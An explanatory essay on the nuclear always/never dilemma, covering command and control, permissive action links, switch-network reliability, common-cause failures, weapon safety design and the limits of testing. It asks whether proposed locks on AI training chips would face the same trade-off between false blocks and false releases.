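# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command, and whether locks on AI chips face it too

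## What is the always/never dilemma?

The always/never dilemma is a problem in nuclear command. A state that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack needs them always to work when its leaders order their use and never to work otherwise, whether because of an accident, a thief, a misread message or an officer acting alone. Measures that help meet one of these requirements often make the other harder to meet. Locks inside the computer chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems may face the same conflict.

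Suppose a surprise attack destroys a capital city, killing the head of government and anyone else who could send the code needed to launch the country's missiles. Missile crews far away are alive and their missiles are intact, but they can't launch them, so "always" has failed. "Never" fails if a pilot on alert decides, without any order, to take off and drop a nuclear bomb, and nothing on the bomb stops him.

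People who worked on the bombs took the risk of misguided or accidental use seriously. In late 1960 a senior member of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised a US soldier in West Germany to shoot at the nuclear bombs on German fighter-bombers if he ever feared such use. The story appears in *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory, about efforts to keep the weapons safe and under control (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*).

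### The phrase and what it claims

The phrase "always/never dilemma" comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, who set out the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over US nuclear weapons. Officials tend to state the dilemma's two demands as a rule. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on the nuclear stockpile, says that a US weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. A footnote adds that insiders call this the "always/never rule".

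Always/never is a dilemma because, as Feaver argued, nobody can fully meet both demands. In his US Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) gave the example of spreading the power to launch among lower-ranking commanders. Doing so may defeat an enemy's plan to win with a first strike, but it also raises the risk that someone confused in battle, or acting without permission, will use a weapon.

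Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the accidents and near-accidents of the Cold War, wrote in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the US military commands had been "asked to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted them to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any time, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States. The same leaders wanted there never to be a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan judged that the commands had done worse than outsiders knew at the time, but better than anyone should have expected. He thought there were limits to how safe any organisation could be, however good, and did not blame incompetence.

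"Impossible" here means that no system can be perfect on both sides. A gain on one side need not weaken the other, and Feaver told the senators that earlier leaders had found ways to improve the system without making the dilemma worse. He also held that there is no single best balance, because the right one changes with technology and with the threats a state faces. How much a given safeguard weakens "always" to strengthen "never" is therefore an engineering question that only the record of particular devices can answer.

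Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe a trilemma in which nuclear weapons must always be available, must never go off without authority, and must stay under much tighter civilian control than ordinary arms. The name "always/never" leaves out the third demand. Some of the measures that keep civilians in charge make the other two demands harder to reconcile, so deciding who can unlock the weapons is a separate problem from building a good lock.

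### Safety, security, use control and reliability

Specialists divide the two demands among four properties, and the everyday meanings of their names can mislead. The "always" side is reliability, which the Department of Defense defines as the probability that a weapon will perform as designed and as the military requires. Safety means preventing a nuclear detonation caused by accident, error or an act of nature. Security means protecting weapons from theft, sabotage and unauthorised access.

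Safety and reliability are different subjects, even for engineers working on the same weapon. A bomb casing full of concrete, for example, would be safe but would never work. Reliability engineers study what must function, while safety engineers study how things fail and try to make sure that a weapon in a burning aircraft fails harmlessly.

Use control is the property that matters most for a comparison with chips. It consists of the design features and procedures that allow authorised use of a weapon and protect against deliberate unauthorised use, so it covers both halves of the dilemma. The best-known use-control device is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

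### Authority, ability and the two errors of a lock

*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a survey of nuclear-armed states, centers on the distinction between the authority to order a nuclear strike, which is a legal and political matter, and the ability to carry one out, which is physical and military. For example, a president may have the right to order a strike but depend on a submarine crew, which has no such right, to launch it. Lewis and Tertrais write that in most if not all of these states, authority sits much higher in the hierarchy than ability does.

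Narang (2019) reports in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that Britain's Trident submarines carry all the information the crew needs to launch the missiles. Training, discipline and procedure, rather than the lack of a code, keep the crew from launching without authorisation. US submarine crews now need an authorisation code from outside the vessel.

States narrow the gap between authority and ability in several ways. Under the two-person rule, no one can complete a critical step alone, so a lone rogue has only part of the ability. States also use two kinds of code. Authentication codes carry authority down the chain of command by proving that the person giving an order has the right to give it. Enabling codes, which unlock the missile or warhead, carry the ability to use it.

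A lock gives someone the ability to act only after the proper authority has approved the action. It fails at "always" when it stops something the authority approved (a **false block**), and at "never" when it allows something the authority did not approve (a **false release**).

"Always" can also fail without a false block, as when a warhead is a dud or the enemy destroys a bomber on the runway. The false-block rate is the share of authorised uses that the lock stops, and the false-release rate is the share of unauthorised attempts that succeed. Equal rates can therefore mean very different numbers of errors if one kind of event is far more common than the other.

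There is no wartime data on the false-block rate of nuclear locks, the chance that a lock would stop a properly ordered strike, because the United States began fitting permissive action links (PALs) in the 1960s and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Any estimate of that rate comes from tests, exercises and analysis.

### Assertive and delegative command

Feaver divided command systems into two styles according to who is able to use the weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep close control over both the decision and the physical means, for instance by storing warheads apart from missiles or withholding the codes. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders hold usable weapons and have some freedom to decide when to use them.

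Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* illustrates the choice with whether weapons are kept assembled. A fully assembled weapon can be ready quickly, but little prevents its custodian from using it. A weapon kept in pieces is very hard for a custodian to misuse, but it takes time to put together, and an enemy may destroy the pieces first.

Most leaders would presumably rather keep control than delegate it. But they fear decapitation, a strike that kills the leadership or cuts its communications so that no order to retaliate can get out. Under strict assertive control, such a strike could disable an entire arsenal without destroying any warheads. An adversary who believed this would have a strong reason to attack first and early in a crisis, so the control that prevents unauthorised use could make war more likely. If commanders further down the chain already have the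 ability to launch, the adversary loses this incentive, because killing the president would no longer prevent retaliation.

The United States has delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in advance. President Eisenhower gave an authorisation in May 1957, and instructions based on it allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the President. Feaver and Geers recount that up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Before President Johnson's advisers revised it in 1968, one plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these permissions, but the public record does not show whether any survive.

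Pre-delegation, as this practice is called, is hard to reconcile with locks. It is meant for when commanders have lost all contact with political leaders, so they must already hold everything that a valid launch order requires. A PAL whose code is kept in Washington would prevent the launch that pre-delegation is meant to allow. But a commander who holds everything can also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. Feaver and Geers conclude that the arrangement depends on the commanders' integrity. They note in its favour that it costs almost nothing, whereas communications hardened against every possible attack would be ruinously expensive even if engineers could build them.

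Another way to describe the choice is by what happens to the weapons when central command can no longer send orders. Forces that "fail safe" stay inert without an order, and forces that "fail deadly" remain usable by the people who hold them. Strategists also say that a force "fails impotent" when someone with the right to fire a weapon wants to, but it does not fire. This can be physically the same event as failing safe.

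Later writers have argued that two styles are not enough. Every state must give its forces the ability to fire at some point if it is ever to use a nuclear weapon, so Narang sorts states by when they do it. Narang hypothesizes that Pakistan and North Korea keep tight control in peacetime but would loosen it early in a conflict, because they doubt that their communications would survive, while China would wait until very late and accept the risk that its forces would be unable to fire. These are inferences from public sources about closely guarded arrangements. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, calls the early-crisis pattern "conditional control" and considers it dangerous because it removes safeguards just as confusion and the chance of misjudgement are rising.

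### From weapons to AI chips

A training run produces a new AI model, the program that later answers questions or carries out tasks. Computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers using a very large body of data. The amount of computation needed to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). That is twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase. No single chip could do that much work in a useful time, so developers link thousands of specialised chips to work together.

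That dependence makes chips a natural place to exert control. They are hard to manufacture, and the buildings that house large numbers of them use too much power to hide easily. The worry is that larger training runs produce more broadly capable models, often with abilities that nobody predicted. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* gives this as the reason to watch for large numbers of chips working on a single run.

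Some researchers would go beyond monitoring and have the chips themselves block certain runs. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes chips that could enforce rules agreed between countries, such as a limit on the size of training runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an off-switch inside each chip that prevents the chip from being used without a valid licence. Such locks are mostly proposals. Location checking, which is coming into use in late 2026, establishes where a chip is but does not halt computation.

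Designers of a chip lock would face the same conflict as nuclear designers if making the lock more likely to stop forbidden training also made it more likely to stop permitted training.

The dilemma should be applied to new fields with caution. Feaver and Geers found that it did not apply to cyber weapons in quite the same way, because the United States is under almost constant low-level cyber attack and evidently tolerates it, whereas a single nuclear detonation would be intolerable. The dilemma has its full force only where both kinds of failure are very serious, and whether that is true of AI training is debatable.

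The comparison between nuclear locks and control over AI training dates from at least 2024, when Sastry, Heim and co-authors examined how governments might use computing power to govern AI. One option they considered was to divide the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Chips would begin work only after every party had cryptographically signed the job. They cited PALs as a precedent, describing them as systems that need several authorised people to unlock a weapon. That description conflates two safeguards. A PAL checks a code, while the need for several people comes mainly from the two-person rule or from splitting the code between them. Their proposal is closer to the two safeguards combined than to a PAL alone.

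Sastry, Heim and co-authors called the idea of shared control speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme circumstances would justify it. Their main worry was the veto. Shared control stops a lone actor from starting something dangerous, but it also gives each party enormous power to hold up technical advances, and they noted that well-meant vetoes elsewhere have blocked progress towards the goals they were supposed to serve. For chip locks, this is a worry about false blocks. Each signature the chips require makes a forbidden run harder to start, but it also adds a person who can stop a permitted run by refusing or failing to reply.

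## Why does preventing one failure tend to cause the other?

Adding switches to an electrical circuit has the same double effect as requiring extra signatures for a training run, and the effect is easy to calculate for switches.

Suppose a weapon can fire only if current flows through a switch, which should close only on a proper order. Let *p* be the probability that the switch closes without an order (a false release), and *q* the probability that it stays open despite one (a false block). Let both be 1%.

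When two such switches are connected in series, current flows only if both close. If they fail independently, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely, both close wrongly with probability *p*², or 0.01%. But either switch can now block a proper order, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 1.99%. False releases are therefore a hundred times rarer than with one switch, and false blocks are about twice as common. Connecting the switches in parallel, so that current can flow through either, reverses the figures to 1.99% for false releases and 0.01% for false blocks.

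A switch added in series makes the circuit less likely to close because it adds a condition, while a switch added in parallel makes it more likely to close because it adds another path. Both effects hold whether or not anyone gave an order, so each change makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

The two error rates add up to 2% for a single switch and to exactly 2% for either pair. Kaufmann, Grouchko and Cruon (1977) show in *Mathematical Models for the Study of the Reliability of Systems* that when *p* and *q* are equal, adding one switch never lowers the total, however it is connected. If one kind of failure is more common, a second switch lowers the total if it guards against that kind. Page and Perry (1988) note in *Optimal 'series-parallel' networks of 3-state devices* that a pure series or pure parallel arrangement would be the most reliable if the parts could fail in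 only one way. A pure arrangement can also be best when both kinds of failure occur, if one is much more common than the other.

### How four switches can reduce both errors

With four switches, both error rates can fall at once. If two series pairs are connected in parallel, current flows when both switches in either pair close. Each pair closes wrongly with probability 0.01%, so the false-release rate for the two pairs is about 0.02%. A false block happens only if both pairs fail to close. Each fails with probability 1.99%, so the false-block rate is 1.99% of 1.99%, or about 0.04%.

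| Arrangement | Switches | False release | False block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single switch | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two in series | 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two in parallel | 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| One in series with a parallel pair | 3 | 0.02% | 1.01% |
| Two series pairs in parallel | 4 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Two parallel pairs in series | 4 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Two series pairs in parallel, with each switch replaced by a copy of that network | 16 | 0.000008% | 0.00006% |

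The general result comes from work on relays, the electrically operated switches that telephone exchanges depended on. A single switching operation could need as many as 10,000 relay contacts, according to *Theory of Open-Contact Performance of Twin Contacts* (1954), a Bell Labs paper, and a speck of dust could stop a contact from working. If each contact failed once in 10,000 uses, an operation that needed all 10,000 would fail 63% of the time.

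Moore and Shannon (1956) proved in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* that enough relays, properly arranged, make a circuit as reliable as its designer wants, however unreliable the relays are. Their technique is to replace each relay in a network with a copy of the whole network, and to repeat this as often as necessary. The last row of the table shows the effect of doing this once. Drăgoi and Beiu (2019) extend the technique in *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks*.

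Repetition works because the network widens the gap between low and high probabilities of closing. If each switch closes with probability *x*, the network of two series pairs in parallel closes with probability 2*x*² − *x*⁴, which is smaller than *x* when *x* is below about 0.62 and larger when *x* is above it. Repeatedly replacing each switch with a copy of the network therefore pushes a low probability towards zero and a high one towards certainty. With 1% errors, each switch closes 1% of the time without an order and 99% of the time with one, so repetition makes both kinds of error rarer.

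Other relays may need a network with a different tipping point. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the tipping point must lie between the relay's probability of closing without an order and its probability of closing with one. A relay that closes equally often in both cases is useless, because its position doesn't indicate whether anyone gave an order.

### What the extra reliability costs

The improvement requires more parts because the network must guard against both errors. Suppose its designer wants each error to require at least three switch failures. Every route through the network must then contain at least three switches to prevent false releases, and cutting every route must require at least three open switches to prevent false blocks. Moore and Shannon showed that the network needs at least as many switches as the product of these two minimums, which here is nine.

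Three 1% switches in series would bring the rate of false releases down to one in a million, but bringing both errors down to that level takes at least nine such switches. The sixteen-switch network in the table is enough.

Adding switches in the wrong place can also raise the total error rate. For *m* parallel branches with *n* switches each, the false-release rate is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ and the false-block rate is (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)ᵐ. Adding a third two-switch branch to the four-switch network cuts the sum of the two rates from about 0.06% to 0.03%. A fourth branch raises it to 0.04%, because false blocks are already so rare that reducing them further gains little, while each new branch gives current another path through.

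Even the best network involves a trade-off between the two errors. The two four-switch networks in the table have the same parts, and which is better depends on which error does more harm. Drăgoi and Beiu proved that, in the family of regular networks they studied, no arrangement of a given number of parts is best at both staying open and closing. The best choice can also depend on how unreliable the parts are. *Characterization of locally most split reliable graphs* (2025) cites a proof that, with very few exceptions, no network of a given size gives the best chance of a connection at every failure rate. A designer who knows *p* and *q* only roughly may therefore pick the wrong network.

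So the conflict is unavoidable when the number and quality of parts are fixed. Designers can ease it by using better parts, which lowers both *p* and *q*, or by adding parts in a suitable arrangement.

Building a reliable system from unreliable parts can take a very large number of extra parts. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem for computing elements rather than relays. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) describes an example in which each element gives a wrong answer one time in 200. Using 60,000 times as many elements reduces the error probability to one in a hundred billion billion.

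Shannon explains that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote would not have been enough, because unreliable parts would also have to count the votes. Relay networks avoid this problem because plain wire combines the relays, and the calculations assume the wire never fails. In a real lock, every signal may have to pass through one component, and the lock can then be no more reliable than that component.

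### Failures with a shared cause

All of these figures depend on the switches failing independently. A fire, a power surge or a manufacturing defect can make several switches fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Multiplying the separate failure rates then gives far too low a probability that they fail together.

Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects every switch at once. If each switch fails 1% of the time, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1%. Two switches in series then have a false-release rate of about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent. The four-switch network has error rates of about 0.12% and 0.13%. That is still much better than a single switch, but adding more switches of the same kind cannot bring either rate below 0.1%.

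This calculation is a simple version of the beta-factor model, one of several methods for common-cause failures in the risk handbook of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The shared fraction has to come from records of past failures. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimated the parameters of such models for US nuclear power plants from failure data through 2020. A newly designed lock has no comparable record, so its designers would have to guess the fraction or use a figure from other equipment.

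Physical separation helps against some shared causes of failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns are independent when computers have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and good shielding. They reject this assumption for design mistakes. Ten identical locks share any design mistake, even if they are stored in separate rooms.

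One possible remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that programming errors come from human reasoning, and people working separately can make mistakes in the same places.

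The difference greatly affects estimates of safety. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote on an action every second, each failing once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two programs fail together within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

Duplication also doesn't help when an order is ambiguous. The switches in these examples either receive an order or don't, but a chip lock might have to determine what a computation is for, and every copy of the lock would rely on the same unclear evidence.

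### Intelligent opponents

Failure rates describe chance events, but an attacker does not try inputs at random. An attacker can study a lock, buy a copy to practise on and look for a flaw that all its parts share. Someone who finds such a flaw can defeat ten identical safeguards almost as easily as one. Security then depends on how much effort it takes to find the flaw, which *p* does not measure.

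Some forms of redundancy help the attacker. In the four-switch network, the second series pair raises the chance of an accidental release by only 0.01 percentage points, but it gives an attacker another route through the lock, and the attacker can choose the weaker of the two. An opponent who wants to stop authorised use would instead look for something every route depends on, such as a shared power supply.

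People can defeat redundancy too. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security. An added guard may be an accomplice who helps thieves get past the others, which is a common-cause failure. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to catch what they miss, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. In terms of the switch example, shirking means that adding a guard raises the failure rate of the guards already there.

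*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation that supported two of these three mechanisms, including the common-cause one. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but it cannot show how often real guard forces fail in this way. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still make a plant substantially safer. Likewise, the four-switch network with shared failures is worse than the simple arithmetic suggests but still much better than one switch.

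### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Testing can quickly reveal a high failure rate, but showing that a rate is very low takes many more trials. To be 95% confident that a device fails less than once in a million uses, engineers need about three million trials without a failure. If they change the design in response to a failure, they have to start again.

Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. It would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. US safety limits for nuclear weapons also involve very small probabilities, so nobody could check them just by storing weapons and waiting for a failure.

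Testing each part separately and multiplying the results again assumes that the parts fail independently, which is just as hard to test. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a test lasting a century would probably still produce no joint failures. The engineers might then conclude that the programs were independent.

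Finding and fixing mistakes does not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, removing six bugs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. Butler and Finelli projected this trend forward and found that the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims about software's reliability.

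Devices that people seldom use are a partial exception, because engineers can fit many years of use into a short test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion target falls to 16 days. This estimate holds only if the test inputs resemble those the device will receive in use. Engineers cannot ensure that for a lock, even one that checks a code only a few times a year, because they cannot reproduce every possible accident or predict everything an attacker will try.

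## How are nuclear weapons kept from detonating until ordered?

US weapon designers learned how accidents affect nuclear weapons largely from actual accidents. The official list for 1950 to 1980 contains 32, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, traces today's safety rules to these accidents, particularly four in the 1960s.

In January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out as the aircraft broke apart. One parachuted down almost undamaged, and the other broke up when it hit the ground. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base, Indiana, and caught fire. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its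 four bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The fire destroyed its four bombs, and the cleanup took four months.

Three of the four bombers were on airborne alert, which kept loaded aircraft in the air so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. The fourth was on an alert exercise. Airborne alert was meant to serve the "always" side of the dilemma, but it had put the weapons in danger, and the United States ended it the day after the Thule crash.

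In early bombs, the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted shortly before use, often in flight. A bomb that crashed without its capsule could not produce a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance, could be ready sooner, and could be used on missiles, which have no crew to insert a capsule in flight. But because a sealed weapon always contains its nuclear material, crews could no longer prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, such as an aircraft fire, by keeping the capsule out.

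*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that the safety of these weapons at first rested on untested assumptions. For instance, engineers assumed that a short circuit to ground would turn a weapon into a dud. When they later tested wiring, circuit boards and switches under accident conditions, the parts behaved unpredictably and could let electricity reach the circuits that charge the weapon for firing.

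A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft, as at Goldsboro, goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose, so a device that senses only the fall cannot distinguish the two. At Bunker Hill, the weapons went from extreme cold into a fuel fire, a combination their designers had not anticipated. The laboratories concluded that they could not list every accident in advance, so they needed designs that would stay safe even in accidents nobody had thought of.

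*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), a history by an engineer who spent three decades on the subject, reports that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the Goldsboro bombs respond better. The kits were still in the supply pipeline, and the Air Force had not yet installed them.

### The 1968 limits

In a letter of 14 March 1968, Carl Walske set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. Walske chaired the committee that linked the Department of Defense with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. His limits, now known as the Walske criteria, apply before launch or, for a bomb, before the first arming signal. In normal environments, the probability that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal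 environments, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

The older requirement limited the risk of detonation to one in a million, but didn't specify whether that meant per weapon or per accident. Stevens recounts that Walske saw a political danger in this ambiguity. If the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in 100. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident, which is a much smaller risk because few weapons are ever in an accident. But every weapon spends years in storage and handling, so everyday conditions needed a stricter limit. At one in a billion per weapon lifetime, the risk for the whole stockpile is one in 100,000.

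Normal environments are the storage, transport and operating conditions in which a weapon must remain fully reliable. Abnormal environments are conditions in which it is not expected to remain fully reliable, such as a fuel fire, a lightning strike or submersion. The military and the laboratories negotiate both lists for each weapon, in a document that covers its path from the stockpile to the target.

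A nuclear weapon has conventional explosive packed around its nuclear core. When detonators set off the explosive in the right way, it compresses the core and starts the chain reaction. A crash can also set off the explosive at a single point, which no switch can prevent. Under a related limit, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must then be no more than one in a million. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) requires the design of the nuclear parts themselves to provide this protection, without help from any added safety device.

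This limit also had to become more exact. Stevens describes a design in which a detonation at one particular point had about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Its defenders argued that an accident had perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance of striking that exact point, and multiplied the two figures to get one in a million. In April 1968 a new definition ruled out this argument by applying the limit to a detonation at any point, including the worst one. Stevens thought the episode showed a basic weakness in such calculations, which can hide large uncertainties in the numbers they combine.

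### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia responded to the accidents with a system called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a report for the House Armed Services Committee (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), dates the system's development to 1972 and its entry into the stockpile to 1977. ENDS combines three principles, which Sandia Laboratories (1972) set out in an early working paper.

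Isolation means keeping electrical energy away from the detonators. A barrier encloses the detonators and their firing circuits in a space called the exclusion region. Arming and firing power can enter only through small openings, and each path has a strong link, a switch that lets energy through only after it receives the right input. The switch is rugged enough to keep blocking energy during a severe accident.

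Incompatibility means choosing inputs that an accident is very unlikely to supply. One such input is energy. Wolfgang gives the example that designers avoid operating a weapon on 440-volt, three-phase power because many commercial buildings and machines use it. The choice matters even behind a good barrier because, as Donnell notes, every barrier leaks a little. Small leaks do no harm if the detonators need a kind of energy that is rare in the weapon's surroundings. The other input is information, in the form of a special arming signal.

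Inoperability means that the weapon becomes unable to detonate before its protection fails. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, that is built to fail permanently at a lower temperature or under less crushing force than the strong links can withstand. Wolfgang compares a weak link and a strong link to an ice-cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire. The ice cream melts long before the lock softens enough to give way.

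An authorised use has to go through these steps in order. In the arrangement Drell and colleagues describe, an operator's coded input operates one strong link, and motion that matches a real flight operates the other. Power can then reach the firing circuits, which can charge and fire the detonators if the weak link is intact.

### A signal that shows human intent

The coded input exists because of accidents like Goldsboro. Many older arming circuits responded to a steady 28-volt supply, which is common in aircraft and could reach a weapon through damaged wiring. A weapon that needs a particular pattern of pulses is much harder to arm by mistake. According to *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a Sandia report, the signal's purpose is to communicate an unambiguous intent to detonate, in a form that everyday conditions and a wide range of poorly defined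 accidents are unlikely to imitate.

*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a computer scientist's survey of unclassified sources, gives the pattern's length as 24 bits. There are about 17 million sequences of that length, and the receiving device locks up after a single wrong bit, so a burst of random pulses would get one attempt with a one-in-17-million chance of success. Damaged equipment may also produce regular pulses, so designers have to choose a pattern that resembles neither random noise nor the usual repeating signals.

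How the signal originates matters as much as its pattern. If a computer or circuit in the aircraft stored the complete signal, a fault might release it. In one concept from the 1972 working paper, a crew member would turn a knob to wind a spring. When the crew member let go, the spring would unwind and generate the pulses, so no signal could exist until someone had supplied the energy by hand.

The unique signal isn't secret, because publishing the pattern doesn't make a lightning strike more likely to reproduce it. The signal protects against accidents, but it can't stop a person who has the weapon and knows what to send, so preventing unauthorized use requires other measures.

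### Sensors for a real flight

The second kind of input comes from an environmental sensing device, which closes a circuit only after it detects conditions typical of the weapon's intended delivery. The idea grew out of a dispute over whether guards alone were enough. In January 1958 a military safety group reviewed the warhead for the first US ballistic missiles. It wrote that anyone with knowledge of the circuits, some equipment and a little time could detonate the warhead, and that physical security was therefore the main protection. Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer in charge, wanted the protection built into the warhead, so he added a pair of switches that responded to motion.

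His group first intended the switches to close as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. The Army objected that they might interfere with other equipment at a critical moment, so the designers reversed them to respond to the acceleration of launch. People at the time described the switches as guarding against mishandling rather than controlling the final arming of the warhead. A technician who tested the wrong connector on the ground could no longer complete the circuit.

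A warhead's acceleration sensor measures both how strong an acceleration is and how long it lasts. Dropping the warhead in a warehouse may jolt it violently, but only for an instant, whereas a missile's engine pushes for much longer. Designers can also require a combination of conditions. A shell fired from a gun is pushed sharply and spins rapidly at the same time, and few accidents produce both.

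According to the 1972 paper, these sensors have limits. A tumbling object can produce forces that resemble those of a launch. No sensor can distinguish an intended launch or drop from an accidental one, because the motion is the same. Some weapons, such as demolition charges, have no flight to detect. A demolition charge stays where soldiers place it, under the same conditions as in storage, so its safety has to depend entirely on human input.

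More recent warheads combine the two approaches. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes a missile warhead with a launch accelerometer and two strong links. If the missile performs as it should, the accelerometer closes several circuits and power begins to reach the system. Each strong link still needs its own unique signal, in case an accident bypasses the accelerometer or supplies power in some other way.

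### Why two modest safeguards are better than one perfect one

Wolfgang explains that designers meet a limit of one in a million by placing two strong links in series, each with no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of letting energy through in an accident. If the links fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million.

Designers prefer this arrangement mainly because they can test it. Confirming a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with three million for a rate of one in a million. Wolfgang estimates that the one-in-a-million rate would take fewer, tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but even that is more than the factories would ever make for the weapons. Realistic accident tests also tend to destroy the part.

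The limit of one in a billion for everyday conditions follows from adding a third safeguard, an ordinary safety switch that also fails at most once in 1,000 times. Designers don't expect this switch to survive an accident, so they count it only in normal environments. If a truck crashes and brings down a power line on the warhead, for example, they assume the crash has damaged or bypassed the switch, so the two strong links must keep the current out.

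If even one strong-link failure in 1,000 had a cause that defeated both links, the chance of a joint failure would be about twice the limit. Differences between the links reduce this risk, because a mistake in one design is less likely to appear in the other. One link may respond to an operator's signal and the other to flight, or one may work electrically and the other magnetically, as in the warhead that Sandia Lab News describes.

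A single fire can make almost any two devices in the same warhead fail. If it lasts long enough, both strong links will fail, and nobody can predict exactly when each will. A third strong link would have the same problem. The weak link avoids it by failing harmlessly before they do. Designers call this the thermal race. They base it on simple material properties, such as melting temperature, which they can predict more confidently than the course of a fire.

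Nobody can show that the complete weapon meets the limits. Drell and colleagues judged it physically impossible to confirm risks of one in a million or one in a billion for every contingency. They had reason for caution because new three-dimensional computer models had shown that some older warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than two-dimensional models had suggested. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had ENDS, thirteen years after its introduction. For the weapons that had it, the case for safety rested on tests of the parts and an argument about how those parts would fail.

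### Letting a damaged weapon die

The weak link relies on the military's concession that a weapon need not work once it is in an abnormal environment. This concession made the always/never dilemma easier. If an aircraft fire permanently disables a bomb, the military considers that a success.

Once a weapon has been in an accident, "always" no longer applies to it. Adding a switch in series normally reduces false releases but increases false blocks. After an accident, a false block does no harm, so designers can favour "never" as heavily as they like. They can use parts that break the circuit when they fail, and parts whose failure disables the weapon.

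In normal environments the original conflict remains, because both strong links have to operate when someone sends the right inputs, and the weak link has to survive years of storage and then a flight to the target. If each of the three had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in this way, together they would stop about 0.3% of authorised detonations. Better parts can reduce that figure, but each device still adds some chance of failure.

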